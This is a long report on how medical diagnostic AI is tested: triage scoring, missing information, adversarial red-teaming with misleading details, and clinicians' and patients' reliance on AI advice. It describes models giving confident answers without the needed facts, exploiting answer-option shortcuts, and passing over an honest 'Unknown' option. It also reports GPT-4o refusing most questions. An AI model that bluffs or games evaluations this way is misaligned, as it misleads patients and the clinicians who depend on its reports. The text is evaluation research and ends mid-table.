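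The model receives a GP intake summary with the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. It lists up to five possible diagnoses and can flag one of them as concerning, which counts as escalating the patient. Escalation means acting beyond routine care at this visit, for example by arranging a scan or a same-day referral. The October 2026 run used 900 cases, 640 serious and 260 benign. All the patients are synthetic and come from DDXPlus, a public dataset that covers only 49 conditions.

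Mistakes have different costs:

| Patient | What the model does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Doesn't escalate, or flags only something harmless | 7 |
| Serious | Escalates, but names the wrong danger | 1 |
| Benign | Escalates needlessly | 1 |

Serious and benign patients each count for half of the final penalty, however many there are of each. A score of 100 means no mistakes, and 0 means doing no better than escalating every patient with the same flag, "possible heart attack". The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of serious cases, named the wrong danger in 5.3% of them and escalated 27.7% of benign cases. Its penalty was 7 × 0.019 + 0.053 = 0.186 per serious case and 0.277 per benign case, which average to a final penalty of 0.23.

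Escalating every patient misses nobody who is seriously ill, but the single flag is for the wrong danger in 74.4% of serious cases, and every benign case is a false alarm. The average penalty is therefore (0.744 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.87. Opus avoided 0.64 of that 0.87, for a score of about 73.5.

Cortico tested 20 models. These are some of the results, with three simple policies for comparison:

| Model or policy | Score | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
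|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 5.0% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Statistical rule based on the dataset | 12.8 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Escalate everyone with one flag | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| Escalate nobody | −301.4 | 100% | 0% |

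The differences among the top five models were small enough to be due to chance. Price did not predict performance either. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* reports that GPT-6 Luna, which answered all 900 cases for $0.46, did not score reliably below GPT-6 Astra, which cost $21.97. The gap between the best and worst models was very large, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, missed almost half of the serious cases.

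Even with a penalty of 7 for each miss, the combined score can hide how many serious patients a tool misses, which is what supporters of this view care about most. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 score within about two points of each other, yet Kimi missed 32 serious patients and GPT-5.2 missed 13. GPT-5.2 lost its points mainly by sending too many healthy people for tests. A rural clinic hours from a hospital and a city practice beside one might reasonably choose differently between them, but only if they can see both error rates. The problem is starker with the statistical rule, which misses more than one serious patient in five and still scores higher than a policy that misses none.

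The miss rate is also an average across diseases. GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of 640 patients with serious conditions (2.2%), and 11 of those 14 had pancreatic cancer. The test included only 25 patients with that disease, so the model missed 44% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 missed a large share of patients with only two diseases: sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease (7 of 8), and cluster headache (5 of 8). Only the Llama models missed any heart attacks or cases of angina, which is good news for the woman with chest pain and more useful to her GP than the overall rate.

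The patients in the test are synthetic, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from these numbers. In DDXPlus, serious conditions are 4 to 16 times as common as in published primary care figures, which is why Cortico weights the two groups equally. If 5% of a practice's patients had a serious condition and Opus performed as it did in the test, then among 1,000 patients it would miss about one of the 50 serious cases and needlessly escalate about 263 of the other 950. Only 16% of the patients it escalated would have a serious condition. Dutch GPs do about as well when they refer patients with chest pain, but the comparison is loose because their patients are real and have a single complaint.

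The format also leaves out some of a GP's judgement. A cancer referral within two weeks and an emergency airway assessment both count as escalation, and there is no option to see the patient again the next day. Cortico set aside cases with no clear right answer after clinicians questioned many of the original labels. Models probably do worse on those cases, so the published miss rates are likely too low for complicated patients.

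### Potential harm and actual harm

No patient received the advice in either benchmark. Wu and colleagues accept this and warn against reading their figures as rates of real clinical events, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* makes the same point about most comparisons between models and doctors. Several things must go wrong before a bad recommendation injures someone. If GPs caught half of the severe errors, and a fifth of the rest led to serious harm, a severe error rate of 2.9% would become a serious harm rate of 0.29%. Those fractions are invented, and the real ones surely vary between clinics and kinds of error. Without the real fractions, a clinic can't work out from a severe error rate how many patients a tool will hurt.

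In response to the objection that a clinician will catch the mistake, Wu and colleagues argue that doctors are busy and that people check less carefully when a tool is usually right, which is called automation bias. A better model's remaining errors could therefore be more likely to reach a patient. The large share of omissions strengthens their case because omissions are harder to notice. A doctor may spot the danger in a plan to repeat a harmful infusion, but a plan that lacks one essential test may look sensible. The doctors in NOHARM's cases had also asked for help because they were unsure, so they were less likely to notice what was missing. In the study's own randomised trial, physicians often left out essential advice that the AI had given them, so human review can also remove good recommendations. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to check its advice.

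In their first version, Wu and colleagues also found that the best models made safer recommendations than general physicians working without AI, and that every model was safer than doing nothing. These results support the case against long delays, but doing nothing is a weak standard for comparison. The doctors who wrote these questions had asked a specialist and received an answer. Where a specialist replies within a few days, a tool should be judged against that reply. The comparison with a generalist working alone is more relevant where no specialist is available.

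Severity ratings are also matters of judgement. Yesil (2026), in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, reports that expert clinicians using a new ten-point evaluation tool struggled to agree on whether AI health advice was even acceptable. Wu and colleagues, however, report that their three raters agreed 95.5% of the time on actions that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate. Their definition of agreement is generous, because it counts scores of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though a 7 means that omitting the action would do at most mild harm and a higher score means moderate harm or worse. Raters can therefore meet this definition while differing considerably on how harmful an omission would be.

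As a safeguard, the first version counted an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise moved it to a lower level. This rule probably makes the measured rate of severe errors too low, which is safer than making it too high when the claim is that models make too many such errors. Some bias remains because the raters' standards reflect practice at academic medical centres, and a rural family doctor with no scanner nearby may have good reasons to act differently.

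Disagreement about severity undermines a weighted score more than a count of severe errors. The weighted score requires raters to assign thousands of actions to the right severity level, and someone must then decide how many mild harms equal a severe one. Cortico calls its figure of 7 provisional. A count requires clinicians to agree only on the worst errors, where agreement is more likely. Before testing a triage tool, a practice could list the few mistakes it is least willing to accept, such as sending home a patient who had cardiac-sounding chest pain yesterday, and ask the developer how often the tool makes each one.

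## The view that a tool must be tested on incomplete information

The right advice for the woman with chest pain depends on when the pain started, which the written cases so far have stated. If she types only that she had tight chest pain and feels fine now, medical knowledge alone can't determine the right advice. A safe tool must detect that the time is missing and ask for it. If she doesn't reply, it should state the time period its advice covers, for example by telling her that pain within the last three days needs hospital assessment today at the latest.

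Supporters of this view want developers to test how a tool behaves when information is missing, because most consultations begin with gaps. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) note in *MedClarify* that patients typically report their main symptom but often leave out its timing, their medical history or the drugs they take, so clinicians have to ask. A test made of complete cases doesn't check whether a tool would ask. A tool can do well on it and still be prone to over-commitment, which is giving a confident, definite answer without the information needed for it. NOHARM's reworded cases don't test for this either, since the right advice is the same in every version.

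One objection is that doctors routinely have to act on incomplete information. A tool that needed every fact before giving any output would be useless in a short appointment, and one that referred every doubtful case to hospital would send many healthy people there. A fair test therefore has to detect both needless caution and conclusions drawn from too little information, and many tests detect only one of these.

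### How a fact goes missing

Sometimes the fact is missing because nobody has asked for it. If a chatbot advises the woman after her first message without asking when the pain came on, that is a mistake its developer can fix with better questions. Even a fixed questionnaire for chest pain would do, as long as it includes that question.

Patients sometimes don't tell a chatbot a relevant fact, even when asked about it. A patient who gets breathless on the stairs may not mention it because she puts it down to her age. These omissions depend on the patients as well as the chatbot, so developers can't study them with written cases alone.

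Patient records sometimes have blank fields. When a risk predictor runs through a practice's records overnight, nobody is available to supply the missing values, so its developer has to decide in advance whether to fill each blank with a typical value, treat "not recorded" as a separate category or return no result. The AI stethoscope has a similar problem with noisy recordings, and testers can check whether it requests another recording or returns a yes or no anyway.

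A blank field in a patient's record can carry information, because doctors order tests for a reason. If a record contains a troponin result, even a normal one, some doctor was worried about the patient's heart. If the field is blank, probably nobody was worried. An algorithm trained on such records can learn that a blank means low risk, which may be correct in the practices that supplied them. But in a rural clinic with no laboratory, the troponin field is blank for every patient, including those having a heart attack. Filling the blank with a normal value would make the same mistake. Testing the tool on records from clinics that order few tests, or reproducing their pattern of gaps, would be better than deleting fields at random, because blanks in real records are not random.

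The same signal makes tests built from hospital records too easy. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, includes a version of the diagnostic task in which the model gets the history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports in one message. The paper compares this to second reading, because the evidence was "already selected and collected by the treating clinicians". A triage tool has to work before clinicians have selected and collected that evidence.

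*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) presented the same 1,053 cases to language models in several forms, including the usual benchmark summary and a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. The models scored much higher with the summary. Some of that advantage may come from a fuller patient history, so the paper treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Hindsight is hard to remove from the summaries. When the researchers deleted the words for diagnoses, tests or treatments and retrained a simple text classifier, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Hindsight inflated the models' scores more than it changed their ranking, so a buyer can still use these benchmarks to help compare models, but not to predict how often a model will be right at a first visit.

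### Right answers without the evidence

If a tool still gets the right answer after someone has removed the evidence for it, it must have found the answer some other way. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The multiple-choice questions came from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, and each paired a short case with an image such as an X-ray or a photograph of skin. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2026.

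Removing the image lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. GPT-5 may have kept most of its score because many questions don't need the image, so the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing would score 20% on these, but four of the six models got between 34% and 38% right without the image. GPT-4o, the most cautious model, had by far the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer.

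Further changes suggested where the extra right answers came from:

| Change to the 175 questions | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Answer options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| Two wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing a question's wrong options with irrelevant ones should make the question easier, and GPT-5 did do better when it had the image. Without the image, its accuracy fell to chance. It had apparently been using the original wrong options as clues, either because it had seen the question during training or because some sets of options reveal the answer. Gu and colleagues call such methods shortcuts. In 40 questions, they also replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped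 from 83.3% to 51.7%, although they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

The 38% casts doubt on the original scores, because a right answer on these questions is weak evidence that the model read the image. It does not measure how often the models behave dangerously, since the prompt told them to reply only with an option, and guessing is reasonable when a choice is required. One variation does provide evidence about behaviour. When the team replaced a wrong option with "Unknown", most models became slightly more accurate, which suggests that they ruled it out as a wrong answer even though it was the only honest choice.

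### Deleting half of a patient's message

Gu and colleagues removed images, but a patient using a chatbot is more likely to leave out part of the story. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A reply passed if it acknowledged that something was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. In one failure, a woman six weeks after giving birth asked for a three-month plan for mild depression. GPT-5.5 supplied a full plan without mentioning that important facts might be missing.

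Afrasyab also altered 100 MedQA questions in two ways. One version removed the right answer and added the option that none of the others was correct. The other removed the patient's history and added the option that there was not enough information. The prompt warned the models that such an option might be the right one. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer when it shouldn't have:

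| Model | Half of last message deleted | Right answer removed | History removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 6% | 15% |

The models got 92% to 96% of the unaltered exam questions right, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. Opus did best in conversation and worst on the exam questions with the right answer removed, and Gemini did the reverse. A repeat with 300 exam questions gave a similar result. A developer therefore can't use altered exam questions, which are easy to mark, as a substitute for testing conversations.

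The conversation figures are rough. Opus's 6% is three replies out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. The figures also depend on a single judge, GPT-5.5, and other judges rated GPT-5.5's own replies less favourably than it did. Afrasyab is the sole author and founded the company that paid for the work.

A bigger problem is that cutting a message in half doesn't always remove anything important. Afrasyab audited 33 of the shortened messages and found that only 19 lacked facts needed for the answer. Seven were requests for rewriting or paperwork. Twenty-four stopped mid-word, which makes the gap obvious. A fluent message that lacks one crucial fact, like the one from the woman with chest pain, is more realistic and probably harder. However, the weak items don't seem to have produced the result, because on clinical questions that did lack necessary facts, a panel of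 four judges still found that Opus over-committed least (7%) and Gemini most (32%).

A deletion test can be badly misleading, as it was on MedMCQA, a second set of medical exam questions. With the history removed, all four models looked overconfident, giving confident answers that were marked wrong 86% to 92% of the time. But these questions are short, and most could still be answered from what remained, so the models should not have been marked down for answering.

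The scoring was also crude. One message about cocaine broke off mid-word, and Gemini's reply mentioned this, included a guess at the rest of the question and warned against the drug. The judge counted the reply as over-commitment, though many doctors would accept it. A better scheme would give separate marks for noticing the gap, asking a useful question and giving safe advice in the meantime.

### Tools that have to ask

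Once a tool notices that information is missing, it has to obtain it. In the 2025 study with patient actors, PaLM 2 had to take the history itself by text chat, and it still diagnosed more accurately than the primary care doctors. Actors are expensive, so most newer tests use a second language model as the patient. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the simulated patient has a case record and discloses only what that record allows. The tool decides what to ask and when to stop.

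A tool's score after asking questions means little without its scores from the opening complaint alone and from the full case. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports the latter two for one of the Qwen3 models, which was not allowed to ask questions. It got 58% of MedQA cases right with limited information and 86% with full information. If the same model reached 72% after asking questions, it would have recovered only half of the missing 28 points.

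*MeDxAgent* (2026) divides the doctor's work among four cooperating AI agents. The system closed 52.3% of the gap between a simpler system and one that had all the information. Three of the four agents lowered accuracy when the researchers added them one at a time, but the complete system performed best. This is another reason to test the finished product rather than its parts.

Wong and colleagues first measured how much each kind of missing information reduced accuracy, using 469 cases and Llama 3.3-70B, an older model. Hiding laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, imaging by 16.6, symptoms by 7.2 and examination findings by 7.1. This is discouraging for primary care, where laboratory results and scans are often unavailable at the first visit.

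Their system, MedClarify, chooses questions by expected information gain. It gives each possible diagnosis a probability *p* and measures the uncertainty across all of them as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when only two are possible and they are equally likely. The system estimates how much the answer to each candidate question would reduce entropy on average, and asks the question with the largest reduction. MedClarify also adjusts the entropy measure so that closely related diseases add less uncertainty than unrelated ones. Wong and colleagues found that, with all the clinical details hidden, MedClarify was 5.7 points more accurate than a system that asked questions without this method, and about 27 points more accurate than one that asked nothing.

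Information gain alone is a risky basis for choosing triage questions, though. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 60% chance of coming from the chest wall, a 38% chance of being acid reflux and a 2% chance of being a heart attack. A question that perfectly separates chest wall pain from the other two yields 0.97 bits. A question that perfectly identifies a heart attack yields only 0.14 bits, because a heart attack was already unlikely. A system that chose questions only by information gain would ask about the chest wall first and might stop before checking for a heart attack. A triage tool also needs to weight its questions by how dangerous each disease is.

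One of MedClarify's own cases shows that a system can get the diagnosis wrong and still triage the patient safely. A 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. The simpler system asks ten questions and diagnoses acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asks about pain spreading to the back, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnoses acute pancreatitis. MedClarify's answer is medically better, but either answer would have rightly sent him to hospital.

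Simulated patients also give answers that real patients couldn't. When the researchers hid the imaging results, MedClarify's questions raised accuracy by 23.7 points, because the simulated patient could draw on the clinical record. A person at home can't report the result of a scan they haven't had. For a patient-facing chatbot, the relevant figure is the gain in accuracy from questions that a patient could answer.

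Some missing information can't be obtained by asking for it. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) presents a test built from real emergency visits for chest pain, in which the model has to request each piece of evidence at a cost. Some of the cases could not be solved from the record because the decisive fact was in another hospital's files, in an image only the radiologist had seen, or in something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. The test still grades the model against the discharge diagnosis in these cases, but it should give a better mark to a model that answers that it cannot tell.

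### Details that mislead

Patients also mention things that suggest the wrong diagnosis. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the example of someone with a minor rash who anxiously mentions a father's recent heart attack. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested models against this sort of distraction with red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026.

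The team gave 16 models MedQA questions and kept 100 that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program then altered each question for up to five rounds, choosing each change based on the model's replies. It could add an irrelevant story, a misleading hint, a physiologically impossible value or extra wrong options, or it could reverse the question, for instance by asking which treatment is *not* appropriate. On average, 94% of the originally correct answers became wrong. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. On 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, with only the first three kinds of alteration, the six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

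These figures are alarming, but the attacker had several tries at each question and needed only one success, so they don't mean that 94% of distracted patients would get bad advice. An attack that worked 43% of the time would succeed at least once on 94% of questions over five independent tries. Most models failed within three rounds, so the real attacks had a higher success rate per try. Reversing a question was the most effective attack on the exam, but patients rarely do this. Doctors can be misled too, and the result would be more informative alongside a score for doctors under the same pressure.

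The HealthBench part is more relevant to practice, because stray stories and mistyped values turn up in consultations. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score there before the attacks but was no more robust than the other leading models during them, so a clinic can't assume that the top-scoring tool is robust. The clinic also needs to know how often a single, ordinary distraction changes the advice. Pan and colleagues designed their attacks to find failures, not to estimate that rate.

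### Scoring both faults

A tool that refuses to answer anything would pass every test of over-commitment. To catch such a tool, testers need cases that can be answered, including some where the missing information doesn't matter. The woman's cholesterol level is an example, because she needs to go to hospital today whatever the level is.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) labels such cases using 16 scoring rules that doctors already apply. One is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose a man of 80 has high blood pressure and nobody has recorded whether he has diabetes. He already has 2 points, so he is at high risk either way. If he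 had neither high blood pressure nor any of the other conditions, and only diabetes was unknown, his total would be 1 or 2, so nobody could tell whether he was at high risk. In general, the answer is settled if the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total falls below it.

The team wrote 94 cases, about a third of them complete, a third incomplete but settled and a third incomplete and open. They tested eight models, each only on rules that it could explain correctly. With complete information, nearly every answer was right. The next table shows the share of right answers on incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with a cautious one, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and claimed that the user would go to prison over a mistake:

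| Model | Settled cases, plain → cautious | Open cases, plain → cautious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% → 72% | 62% → 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

Over-commitment was the more common fault. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to almost nine in ten open cases. The researchers examined the models' step-by-step reasoning and found that 82% of the errors came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item, typically that an unmentioned condition was absent.

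Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing over-commitment inevitably increases needless hedging. This happened with Llama, which declined many cases it could have settled when given the cautious prompt. But Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.2 improved on open cases and did no worse on settled ones, so "inevitably" is too strong. With about 30 cases of each kind per model, small losses could have gone unnoticed. These models are also about a year old, and few diagnoses have as sharp a threshold as CHADS₂.

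The method would carry over to triage fairly easily. A doctor could write a complete case, remove one fact at a time while keeping the message fluent, and mark whether the right advice is still clear. Testers would then report how often the tool gave a definite answer when the right advice was unclear, and how often it hedged when the right advice was clear. A tool that always gives a definite answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one that always hedges would score the reverse.

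Developers can make it easier for a tool to decline to answer by giving it an explicit option to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even very accurate models often answered medical questions when they should have abstained. Offering the explicit option helped far more than altering the question, and larger models or cleverer prompts helped little.

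Letting a tool decline to answer lowers its error rate only if it tends to decline the cases it would get wrong. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. Its developer then lets it decline cases, and it declines 200 that contain 40 of the errors. Of the 800 it still answers, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 2.5%. If it had declined 200 cases at random, they would have contained about 12 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 6%.

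But the 200 patients still need to be diagnosed some other way, and the tool would have been right about 160 of them. If GPs see all 200 and make 10 mistakes, total errors fall from 60 to 30. If the alternative gets more than 40 of them wrong, total errors rise above 60, even though the developer can truthfully advertise the tool's 2.5% error rate on the other patients. A practice therefore needs to know how many patients a tool will leave undiagnosed, and whether it has enough appointments to see them.

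## The view that the clinician or patient using the tool must be tested too

Supporters of this view want testers to measure the tool and its user together, because a diagnostic tool's advice affects a patient only through the person who follows, questions or ignores it. With Penda's assistant that person is a clinician, and with a chatbot at home it is usually the patient. The AI stethoscope can't help a patient whose GP dismisses its result.

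Suppose the woman with chest pain sees a GP who uses an assistant. She needs hospital assessment today, and the assistant either recommends it or wrongly advises waiting:

| Assistant's advice | GP follows it | GP rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: hospital today | She goes to hospital | She stays at home |
| Wrong: wait a few days | She stays at home | She goes to hospital |

Testing an AI assistant alone shows how often its advice is right, but not how GPs respond to it. A GP can wrongly send a patient home by following wrong advice, which may reflect automation bias, or by rejecting right advice. Telling GPs to trust the assistant more would help the patients of sceptical GPs but endanger those of credulous ones, so a test has to count the two mistakes separately.

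### Accepting wrong advice

Good models make too few mistakes for researchers to wait for them, so some researchers insert errors into the models' advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half got the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

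The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

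The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than what a current model would give.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

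The number of patients at risk depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often users follow it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used a tool that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 readings (0.2% of all readings), a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the tool's error. The risk in any one reading is low, but at Penda's 1,000 visits a day, the same rate would affect about two patients every day.

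Counting how often doctors agree with wrong advice can exaggerate automation bias, because they may make the same mistake without the advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The display therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance with so few consultations.

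### Leaving out good advice

Early trials found that doctors gained little from a capable model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine working with and without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors did improve with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

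Wu and colleagues ran a larger study on the NOHARM cases with a stronger model in April 2026. They recruited 101 US generalists, including 46 in internal medicine, 32 in family medicine and 21 in emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. They could use web searches and reference works but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 in a chat window for another two, and anything, including commercial clinical AI, for the last two. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans with the same severity-weighted F1 used for the models' answers.

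Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unassisted physicians and the leading models. Assisted physicians still scored below many models working alone.

One reason is that many physicians hardly used the assistant. GPT-5.4 was available for 404 of the plans, but physicians messaged it for only 222 of them, although some used other AI products instead. Those who messaged it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with better plans. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 also made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers. So the physicians were also contributing things that GPT-5.4 had missed.

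Part of the gap probably reflects how doctors write. The grader often marked a step as missing when a plan only implied it, and many omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may do without writing down. The study is good evidence that doctors neglect useful advice on puzzling cases like NOHARM's, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in routine cases such as a sore throat.

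### When the user is a patient

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians to judge a chatbot's advice, and they also decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both problems with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient, for example a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

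The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
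| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used the chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. This weakens the argument that a chatbot must be an improvement for people who would otherwise use a search engine. People in all four groups also tended to underestimate the urgency, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

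On average, the models' accuracy on conditions was about 26 percentage points lower in conversation with participants than when they were asked directly and given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those. But at least another 34 points were lost after the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition. It typically suggested about two conditions, of which only a third were relevant, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. A chatbot that asked better questions would therefore solve only part of the problem.

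The loss in accuracy was smaller for courses of action, which matter more for safety. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so participants would often have chosen wrongly even if they had received the advice intact and followed it. The models' age matters most here, because all three date from 2024 and current models would very likely choose better. It is unclear whether their users would too, and Bean and colleagues think it possible that better models would only widen the gap. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might pay more attention or panic.

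These models were out of date by the time the study appeared, as critics of compulsory user testing can point out. But collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and paying the participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900 in total, so a developer could afford to repeat the study for each major version of a chatbot. A study with doctors would cost far more.

Simulated users would be cheaper still, but they were a poor substitute for real ones in Bean and colleagues' study. A language model playing the participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, better than the people did. Its results also barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A newer simulator might behave more like a person, but someone would have to check it against real people first.

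### Whether training or better design would close the gap

All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

Many products show their sources so that physicians can check the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, which is outside primary care. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones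 to wrong.

Citations made the physicians easier to persuade, whether or not the AI was right:

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The researchers did not randomly vary the citations, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in them. The numbers in the second row are also small. Still, if a source that looks relevant can lead a doctor to abandon a right answer, developers can't assume that adding citations makes a tool safer. They have to test the citations with users, including on cases where the tool is wrong.

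The neglect of good advice may be easier to fix. An alert like Penda's appears without being requested, so it can reach doctors who wouldn't open a chat window. To reduce omissions, an interface could compare the doctor's draft plan with the model's and list what the draft lacks. This is promising given the finding that physicians' plans would have improved with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions. But longer lists take longer to read, and doctors who see many trivial suggestions may stop reading them.

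### When the tool is more accurate than the doctor

Human review is the usual safeguard against a tool's mistakes, but reviewers can also overrule the tool when it is right. A review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics in August 2026, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics also described algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and said this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

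A rough calculation shows why a better tool changes the value of a doctor's review. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor and the tool make mistakes independently. Suppose also that when only one of them is right, the doctor settles on the right answer 64% of the time. This is close to what Chanda and colleagues found, both when the doctor was right and when the tool was.

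| Tool alone is right | Both are right | Only one is right | Doctor with the tool is right |
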